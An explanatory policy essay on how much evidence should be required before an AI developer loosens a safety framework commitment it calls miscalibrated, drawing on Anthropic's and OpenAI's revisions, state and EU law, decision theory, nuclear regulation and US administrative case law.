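# What evidence should justify loosening an AI safety commitment said to be miscalibrated

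## What does it mean to say that an AI safety commitment was miscalibrated?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and which safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months after Anthropic's first version and replaced it with a second edition in April 2025.

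A loosening revision makes a safety framework require less, require it later, or require it in fewer cases. A developer that loosens a commitment often argues that it was miscalibrated, meaning that it was set at the wrong level, or used the wrong terms, for its own purpose. This is sometimes true, since the early thresholds were partly guesswork, and in 2023 OpenAI described its own levels as "speculative". But a company under commercial pressure also has a motive to find its commitments too strict. The word "miscalibrated" also covers several claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

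### How a safety framework works

Every framework links a threshold to a test, a safeguard and a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, does this for biological and chemical weapons.

The capability threshold describes in words a level of dangerous ability. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what the AI system adds. Here the worry is that terrorists who lack the skill to make a known weapon would get it from the AI model.

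Nobody can test this directly by asking novices to build weapons, so OpenAI tests for abilities that should accompany it. Automated evaluations question the model on topics such as acquiring materials and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. Slower and more expensive studies, such as expert probing or laboratory trials by outside parties, check whether the automated scores reflect the model's real ability. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of it. This is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

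When a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI requires its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to be protected from theft. Before outsiders can use the model, it must also have safeguards against misuse: training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of users, and checks on who gets access. The Critical threshold is higher and covers models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development too, whether or not it plans to release them.

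An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the case for the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and the board can reverse that decision. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out cybersecurity capabilities at the Critical level, the highest in the process, in Astra, then an unreleased model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

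Changing the framework is a separate decision. The screener is the person or body that checks a proposed change before it is accepted. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the company's choice of outside reviewers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but it is in a weak position to refuse them because the company's leadership appoints its members and can act without it.

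Outsiders could also screen proposed revisions. Anthropic plans to have independent experts comment on its periodic Risk Reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Approving new framework wording is a different task, but these experts and assessors would have much of the knowledge it requires. Regulators, journalists and rival researchers can also screen a revision once it is public, but they have less access and are usually too late to stop it.

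### Two ways to get a threshold wrong

A threshold is a proxy for danger, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose models begin to make a catastrophe materially more likely at capability level *d*, and the framework's threshold is *t*. If *t* is lower than *d*, every model between those levels triggers safeguards despite posing little danger. If *t* is higher, every model between them is released with less protection than it needs. The test can add another error, because the score that OpenAI or Anthropic picks as a warning sign may correspond to a capability level other than *t*.

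This picture assumes that danger rises with whatever the threshold measures, which may not be true. A threshold that measures the wrong thing can make both mistakes at once, catching harmless models and letting dangerous ones through, and moving it up or down will not correct this. Anthropic raised a similar concern in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It wrote that predefined tests may "miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

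A threshold that is too low is easier to notice than one that is too high. It delays launches, pulls engineers off other work and uses computing power for monitoring, and the people affected know about it the same week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it was monitoring (inference is the running of a trained model). A threshold that is too high does the developer no harm until somebody gets hurt, and perhaps not even then, if no one can trace the injury back to the missing safeguard. Even if the two errors were equally common, a developer would hear far more about thresholds that are too low, so a screener can't infer much when all the complaints are about those.

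### The claims inside the word "miscalibrated"

Anthropic's changelog is unusually good material here, because it usually gives a reason for each change and the reasons differ in kind.

Calling a commitment miscalibrated can mean that the risk is lower than the developer thought. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard in ASL-3, its package of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that the small number of employees capable of such a theft "does not significantly affect the risk level". Its threat model focused on large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards)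 was a likelier route to that than theft. This is a factual claim, so evidence could refute it. For example, a single insider who leaked the weights onto the internet would give large numbers of people the access that Anthropic was worried about. The company made the same kind of claim in 2024 when it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

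A developer may say instead that it cannot meet the requirement, or that meeting it is too burdensome. Anthropic had once promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the present one. It withdrew the promise in March 2025 because, in its view, the promise "would add unnecessary complexity" when dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. That objection is not about danger. A requirement can be burdensome, or impossible to meet, and still mark the right place to stop, in which case the developer does not yet know how to build the model safely. The burden is evidence of miscalibration only when something less burdensome would protect people equally well. Anthropic did name a substitute, a promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgrades its safeguards, and a screener should ask whether it would protect people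 as well as the old promise. The same question applies to larger changes, including Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations and its dropped commitment to pause.

A developer may also call a commitment miscalibrated because the science or the threat model has changed. Until October 2024, Anthropic's testing rules contained specific numbers, including 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. Anthropic replaced them with general requirements, explaining that "specific methodologies may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". That is surely true in general, but to justify deleting a particular number, the developer has to say which development made it obsolete, and the changelog entry lists none.

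Anthropic gave a further reason in the case of the buffer, which amounts to a claim that the distance to the threshold cannot be measured. It said that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to say how large the buffer should be. (The threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic reworded in April and again in July 2026, ran into similar trouble.) The complaint about the buffer is that science has not advanced far enough, which is easy to confuse with the claim that science has moved on. A danger that no one can measure may be as large as ever, so not knowing the right size for a buffer is, if anything, a reason to keep a generous one. OpenAI has acted on that logic. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to satisfy newer laws in California and the European Union, reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it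 could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had.

So evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. An invoice cannot show that bioterrorism is less likely, and a study showing low risk does not show whether a test is reliable at higher levels. When a developer gives two reasons for one deletion, as Anthropic did with the buffer, each reason needs its own evidence.

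### Why "our competitors do not do this" is a different reason

In the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic gave a reason for loosening it that was unrelated to where its thresholds were set. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

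The argument for giving up a commitment is that the delay it causes increases the risk from everyone else's models by more than the commitment reduces the risk from the developer's own. This could be true even if the threshold were perfectly placed. The added risk matters only if the capability is dangerous when less careful developers have it, so anyone making this argument must assume that the threshold marks a real danger.

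Anthropic's own policy supports this. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a RAND scale, for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It plans protections for its own models that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply to a wider range of uses. If Anthropic had decided that the danger was overstated, it would have lowered the industry recommendation too.

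The evidence that could support a competitive reason is therefore evidence about how far behind rivals are, what safeguards they use, and what they would do during a pause. Capability tests on the developer's own model cannot provide it. A competitive reason for weaker safeguards also disappears if rivals adopt strong ones, whereas a threshold that was in the wrong place stays wrong whatever rivals do. A loosening on competitive grounds should therefore come with a condition for reversing it. Anthropic has written a partial condition of this kind. It says it will delay development as needed to meet the higher standard if it has clear evidence of a lead in highly capable models, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

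### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework shows how these reasons look when they arrive together in one document. The table compares the rules that matter here.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
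| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | For a High model, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is High or lower | For a Critical model, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development; until OpenAI has specified them, it halts |
| Contents of a proposal to change the framework | New wording, with a summary of the evidence for and against | Not specified |

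OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is a claim that the levels were useless, a milder version of the claim that a requirement is too burdensome. It seems right for Low, since Low and Medium models could be released equally freely. But Medium was the ceiling for release. If a model reached High before safeguards, the safeguards had to bring it back down to Medium, and OpenAI planned to check this by rerunning the tests on the safeguarded model. The ceiling may never have mattered in practice, because OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks. But if no model had reached the ceiling, it was untested, and that doesn't show it was useless.

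OpenAI makes a better argument further down the change log, where it calls re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". This is a reasonable concern, because a model that has learned to refuse will score low even if a clever prompt can still bring the ability out. It would justify a new way of checking safeguards, but it does not by itself justify replacing a stated ceiling with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", whose strictness depends on whoever applies it. OpenAI offered no public evidence beyond the two assertions, and gave no example of either problem. It is hard to tell from the text whether the change loosened anything, since the new phrase could turn out stricter or laxer than the old ceiling. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, granted that one could call the lower levels non-functional, but thought they had helped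 people compare models on a scale from no danger to critical.

OpenAI clearly loosened its commitment on persuasion. In 2023, its framework defined High persuasion as the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically. The first example scenario in the framework described a new model that scored High on persuasion and could not be released until safeguards were in place. From April 2025, no level of persuasive ability could delay a release under the framework. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The revised criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

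OpenAI changed the scope of its framework to exclude persuasion. It did not claim that models had turned out to be unpersuasive, or that the 2023 levels had misjudged how persuasion leads to harm. The 2023 framework was also limited to catastrophic risks, with the same figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, but it counted persuasion among them. No measurement of persuasion could confirm or refute a decision about scope. The evidence OpenAI gave with the change was a list of other measures: a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, investigations of misuse, and support for standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. These measures show that OpenAI had not abandoned the subject, but they are not evidence that the old threshold was wrong.

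The topic has since returned as "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI's governance framework lists among its systemic risks and which includes election interference. The framework sets no levels for this risk, calls its approach exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This comes close to saying that the threshold cannot usefully be measured in advance, which is a different reason from the one OpenAI gave in 2025.

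OpenAI also removed the tracked status of nuclear and radiological threats in April 2025, and it explained that decision more specifically. It wrote that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is a claim about measurement, and that a would-be builder still needs fissile material, which is a claim about the level of risk. Outsiders can check both claims. The "measurable" criterion is more troubling because it always allows a danger to be left off the list for being hard to measure. Mowshowitz similarly objected that the revision covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

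Under the clause about rivals, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards do little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from a poorly guarded model. Like Anthropic's reason, this one is about competition, but it depends on how much protection a safeguard still provides rather than on who wins a race. The clause leaves the threshold unchanged. OpenAI cited no rival release that already met the description, and did not need to, because the clause is conditional. Before using it, OpenAI says it would have to rigorously confirm the release, assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to support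 that claim. No other change in the revision came with a comparable statement of the evidence it would need. The weak points are that OpenAI makes the assessment itself, that "meaningfully" is not quantified, and that "more protective than the rival" is easy to satisfy if the rival has almost no safeguards.

The revision also tightened some things. The 2023 definition of Critical cybersecurity included a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. The 2025 definition requires a model to do this only in many hardened, critical systems, a threshold it will reach sooner. A screener therefore has to assess each change separately, since a real improvement in one place is not evidence that a deletion in another is justified.

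OpenAI's general justification for its April 2025 changes does not help much with that. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credited its own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field, but did not name a test result that had led to any particular change. Its 2023 rules required an internal summary of the evidence for and against each proposed amendment. If OpenAI wrote one for the April 2025 changes, it did not publish it with them. The new version no longer mentions the requirement, and the change log does not include dropping it among the twelve key changes.

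Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, but the new version, its third, had not appeared by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still uses the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels from the April 2025 version. That version did not specify safeguards for Critical models, as an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out. OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

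## Who must prove the claim, and how strong must the proof be?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules requiring a developer that changes its safety framework to explain why. None of these rules specifies how good the explanation has to be.

Lawyers distinguish two meanings of "burden of proof." The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence or argument. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter, so it decides the outcome when a screener is unsure. So far, lawmakers have given developers a burden of production and mostly left the burden of persuasion unassigned.

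### What the law requires now

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. If such a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification". The law does not define "justification" either. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

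Because the deadline falls after the change, a company can loosen a requirement, release a model under the looser version, and give its reasons up to a month later. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would break this rule if it invented a test result to support a revision, but probably not if it truthfully said only that a requirement had become burdensome.

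New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's justification clause almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad, so the office may be able to specify what a justification must contain without a new statute. The firm warned that the New York and California laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

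In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the amendments, proposed going further. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A company could not then legally loosen its framework below those standards, however well it argued for the change. How much evidence is enough to justify a loosening that still meets the standards would remain an open question.

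The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same justification clause. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three state laws to require an independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The audit covers compliance with the section that contains the justification clause, so the auditor would check that a justification exists. The same section bans misleading statements, so the auditor could also have to judge whether a justification misleads, and would be able to read the unredacted version. But the Act does not require auditors to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for the change.

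The European Union comes closest to assigning the burden of persuasion. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to keep a changelog describing "how and why" they updated their framework, and to give the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. The updated framework must still be at least "state-of-the-art". This requirement limits loosening, but only weakly if the leading companies all loosen together, since their practice largely determines the state of the art.

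The recitals, which guide how to read the Code, go a little further. In them, signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art measures unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. They also recognise that an alternative method deserves credit if a developer can demonstrate that it is equally safe or safer. Both passages imply that the developer must prove the claim. The Code lists some grounds for reassessing a framework early, such as a serious incident or a safeguard that has become less effective, and all its examples are ways in which risk may have grown. A developer that thinks its framework is too strict can still revise it, but the drafters did not treat excessive strictness as an urgent problem.

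Less obviously, these laws may also not cover the companies' voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. It describes its Preparedness Framework as a separate document setting out its own approach, including where that goes beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise uses separate compliance frameworks for laws such as California's. The disputed loosening revisions have been in the voluntary documents. California defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a regulator could argue that the voluntary documents fit this definition. On the companies' reading, though, either company could weaken a voluntary commitment that exceeds the law without having to justify the change to California.

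### What the companies require of themselves

Anthropic has promised to publish any new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which is earlier than the state laws require. It has also promised to record the differences from the previous version. It usually gives reasons for the changes, but it has not promised to. About once a year, an outside party will review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

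Some other parts of the same policy are stricter. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for improving its safeguards, and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This excludes one bad reason for loosening, and Anthropic could apply the same rule to the whole policy.

The approval rules are also uneven. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report that makes the argument. But Anthropic only has to consult the Trust when changing the policy, so it could write a competitive argument into the policy permanently without the Trust's consent.

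Under OpenAI's governance framework, its legal department oversees updates. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees material updates, and OpenAI publishes the justification for them within 30 days. OpenAI has a better rule for individual models. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasoning and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". OpenAI does not require the same record for changes to the framework, though it would be just as useful there.

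### How sure a screener should be

No rule sets a standard of proof, so a screener has to find one elsewhere. The simplest way is to compare what happens if the developer is right with what happens if it is wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that the commitment is too strict, given all the evidence. Let *B* be the gain from loosening it if it is too strict, for example from earlier launches or from useful answers that a filter would have blocked. Let *C* be the harm from loosening it if it is not too strict. Keeping the commitment counts as zero, so the expected value of loosening is

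*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the same formula for physicians deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Their version replaces *C* with the harm of treating a healthy person and *B* with the benefit of treating a sick one. Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so the screener does not need to express either in dollars or lives, as long as both are on the same scale.

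Suppose wrongly loosening a commitment would do 99 times as much harm as rightly loosening it would do good, so that *C* = 99 and *B* = 1. The screener should then accept the change only if *p* is above 0.99. If the developer could notice its mistake and reverse the change in time to avoid most of the harm, *C* might fall to 9, and *p* would then only need to be above 0.9.

These thresholds are easier to use as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the commitment is too strict than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the commitment is too strict, after seeing the evidence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The odds afterwards must exceed *C*/*B*, so a screener who starts from even odds needs a ratio above 99 in the first case and above 9 in the second. The table also shows the ratio for screeners who start out more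 sceptical or more sympathetic.

| | *p* must exceed | Ratio needed from 1:4 odds | Ratio needed from even odds | Ratio needed from 4:1 odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C* = 99, *B* = 1 | 0.99 | 396 | 99 | about 25 |
| *C* = 9, *B* = 1 | 0.9 | 36 | 9 | 2.25 |

A likelihood ratio of 99 is hard to reach with a single test. Suppose a model would pass a capability test as harmless 95% of the time if the threshold were too strict. If the threshold were not too strict, the model might still pass half the time because the testers had failed to bring out its full ability. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises a screener's confidence that the threshold is too strict from 50% to about 66%. For the ratio to reach 99, the chance of a false pass would have to be below 1%.

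Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because tests that use the same elicitation method tend to miss the same abilities. If every result were independent, four passes would be enough for the lower bar and eight for the higher one, but with a shared method, eight passes may be little better evidence than one. A different kind of evidence, which can go wrong in different ways, would usually add more than a repeat.

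Reducing *C* from 99 to 9 also needs evidence. If monitoring either catches the problem in time to prevent all the harm or misses it completely, it has to catch it about ten times out of eleven to justify that reduction. A developer that asks for the lower standard because its change is reversible should have to show that its monitoring is that good. For some changes, no monitoring could be good enough. A company can switch a misuse filter back on, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. So when a company weakens a rule on theft, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it narrowed its insider protection, being able to restore the stricter rule should lower the standard of proof little or not at all. Where the lower standard is available, loosening in stages is a way to qualify for it.

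The formula also shows why even a completely honest developer is badly placed to judge its own case. *B* goes largely to the company and its customers, while most of *C* falls on other people. Suppose a company would gain all of a benefit of 1 but bear only a tenth of a harm of 99. By its own accounts it should loosen once *p* passes about 0.91, but the right threshold for everyone affected is 0.99. Two people who agree about all the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to loosen. This gives a screener good reason to estimate *B* and *C* independently of the developer.

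### When nobody knows the size of the harm

The formula is less helpful when *C* is unknown, as it usually is for AI. If a screener thinks *C* is between 9 and 999 times *B*, the required probability ranges from 0.9 to 0.999, and the likelihood ratio needed from even odds ranges from 9 to 999. A developer and its critics could each choose a value in that range that gives the answer they want.

Averaging over the possible values of *C* gives a single answer, but the worst case tends to dominate it. With a 90% chance that *C* is 9 and a 10% chance that it is 999, the average is 108, most of which comes from the 10% case, and *p* must exceed 0.99. Somebody also has to choose the 10% figure, and there may be no data to base it on.

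The problem is worse if *C* has no upper limit, because the required probability approaches 1 as *C* grows, and if *C* is infinite, no evidence is enough. Anthropic's policy covers harms as severe as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the state laws set a minimum for catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) but no maximum. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that a similar problem can arise in climate economics, where the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks too slowly. A rule that rejects every loosening is little use to a screener. And if keeping the commitment could also lead to an unlimited loss, for instance because a reckless rival took the lead, then *B* is unlimited too and the formula gives no answer.

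A screener can still use the formula in reverse to calculate how large *C* could be before the change stopped being worthwhile, given the developer's evidence and its estimate of *B*. If *p* is 0.95, loosening is justified only when *C* is less than 19 times *B*. The developer can then argue that the harm could not plausibly be that large, and others can dispute this. Another approach is to agree beforehand on how much extra risk is tolerable, which avoids estimating *C* each time. In medicine, a non-inferiority margin sets in advance how much worse a new treatment may be. Nuclear regulators also set an advance limit on extra risk for reactors.

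### How nuclear regulators accept a small increase in risk

The operator of an American nuclear plant often wants to relax a safety requirement, for example by testing a pump less often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.174*, first issued in 1998 and revised most recently in 2018, describes how to apply for such a change using an estimate of its effect on risk. The operator has to make the case, and the Commission's staff evaluate it against five principles:

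1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the operator is explicitly requesting an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning that the plant does not rely on any single barrier to prevent a disaster.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the Commission's published safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change afterwards.

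The fourth principle uses numbers, mainly core-damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year in which a reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged. How the Commission treats a change depends on how much it would add to this frequency.

| Added core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | What the Commission does |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
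| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early, before people nearby can evacuate, are ten times lower.

Suppose a plant with a core-damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 proposes a change that would add 3 in 1,000,000. This falls in the middle row, and the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000, so the Commission can consider it. The Commission would normally turn away the same proposal from a plant with a frequency of 2 in 10,000. The proof required also increases with the risk. An operator asking for a very small increase can often skip calculating the total, and the staff examine an application more closely as it approaches a boundary. They also look at the cumulative effect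 of earlier changes, so that an operator cannot obtain a large increase through a series of small ones.

A change that passes the numerical test because it adds almost no calculated risk can still be rejected if it leaves a plant dependent on one barrier. Requiring more than one barrier protects against errors in the calculation, which can be serious even for reactors.

AI developers have no comparable number. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm in several areas, but its published thresholds are verbal descriptions. No developer has published a limit on how much risk a revision may add. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail even which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

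There are good reasons for the difference. Reactor analysts trace how an accident could unfold step by step, and estimate how often each pump or valve fails from long operating records. The plant changes little from year to year. An AI catastrophe might begin with an attacker who looks for the weakest safeguard, and attackers do not fail at a steady rate as valves do. Developers also replace their models every few months, which makes old records less relevant, and no such catastrophe has occurred from which to estimate a frequency. The nuclear figures also took years to develop. The first full risk study of American reactors appeared in 1975, and the Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, twelve years before the guide.

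AI developers could adopt much of the guide without the number. A screener can check whether a revision leaves a company dependent on a single safeguard, whether the company will monitor what happens, and whether several small loosenings add up to a large one. Developers could also adapt the rule that gives a plant less room when its total risk is higher. A developer whose model may already be past a threshold, or whose remaining safeguards are weak, should have to prove more than one with plenty of margin.

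### Does reversing a safety rule take more than adopting it?

American courts have spent decades on the similar question of how government agencies must justify dropping safety rules they have decided were a mistake. The courts' answers do not bind private companies, but they are a useful guide to what a good explanation contains.

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, restraints that work without any action by the passenger. It expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 it was clear that manufacturers would instead put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that drivers could detach and leave detached. The department's road safety agency concluded that it could no longer be confident the rule would save many lives, and rescinded it before it took effect.

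This was a miscalibration claim based on a real change in the facts, but in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the agency's explanation inadequate. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, an obvious alternative. A majority of five also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An ordinary belt protects only people who remember to buckle it, while an automatic one stays connected until somebody detaches it, so people who did nothing would still be protected. The agency had also argued that the benefits were uncertain. The Court accepted that regulators often have to act under uncertainty, but held that an agency could not justify its decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty".

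Two of the revisions described earlier would have been hard to justify under this standard. Anthropic argued for removing its sixfold buffer partly by appealing to this kind of uncertainty. OpenAI did not explain why it could not keep its ceiling on the risk remaining after safeguards and change only how it checked compliance, just as the road safety agency had not explained why it could not keep the airbags.

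In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a five-justice majority rejected the view, sometimes read into *State Farm*, that an agency needs better reasons to drop a rule than it needed to adopt it. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television and then decided to treat them as indecent. The majority said that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for the new policy, but need not show that they are better than the reasons for the old one. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that an agency must also explain why it changed, which requires it to address whatever had persuaded it before.

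The majority made two exceptions that narrow the disagreement. An agency must give a more detailed justification if its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Court applied the second exception to a labour rule that car dealers had relied on for decades, and refused to defer to the new version because the agency had barely explained it.

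Most miscalibration claims would fall under the first exception. A developer that says the danger is lower than it used to think is contradicting its own earlier finding, so it should explain what was wrong with that finding. OpenAI's removal of persuasion, by contrast, was a change of scope, so ordinary good reasons might be enough under *Fox*, unless others had relied on the commitment. For example, employees may have joined a company because of its commitments, and legislators may have passed weaker laws because companies already had frameworks. The requirement to acknowledge a change applies in every case, and OpenAI did not acknowledge dropping its rule on summarising the evidence.

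*Fox* also helps developers, because the majority distinguished evidence that an agency could easily have obtained from evidence that nobody could obtain. It did not expect the Commission to run a controlled experiment in which children listened to obscenities. Likewise, nobody can run a trial in which novices build real biological weapons. A screener can fairly reject a revision for lacking a study only if the study is feasible.

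### The case against always erring on the side of caution

The argument so far has mostly favoured keeping a commitment when there is doubt. The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under that principle, regulators should act against a possible harm even before anyone has proved it. Sunstein argued that this cannot guide anyone, because precautions also have risks. A regulator who delays a drug in case it is dangerous may cause the deaths of patients who needed it. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. In his view, it seems useful as a guide only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

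An AI biology filter that is too broad stops some terrorists and many more medical researchers. The European Commission's Code acknowledges this problem by encouraging methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A California State Assembly analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

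Sunstein's point implies that *B* in the formula can be much larger than a company's lost revenue. If *B* is 11 and *C* is 99, the required probability falls to 0.9, as it did when reversibility cut *C* to 9. A developer should therefore be allowed to count lives lost because of a commitment, if it gives evidence for them as it would for anything else. The screener should also give little weight to benefits that people could get in another way, for example if approved researchers can already use the model without the filter.

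The usual reply is that some mistakes are permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming, it can be worth waiting even if acting now has a positive expected value. The simple rule leaves this out because it compares loosening now with never loosening. If *B* = 1, *C* = 99 and *p* = 0.995, loosening now has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.495, or 0.5, so loosening passes the rule. But if a study could settle the question in a few months, and the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, then waiting and loosening only if the study supports it has an expected value of 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.9. The screener should therefore wait, even though *p* is above the threshold.

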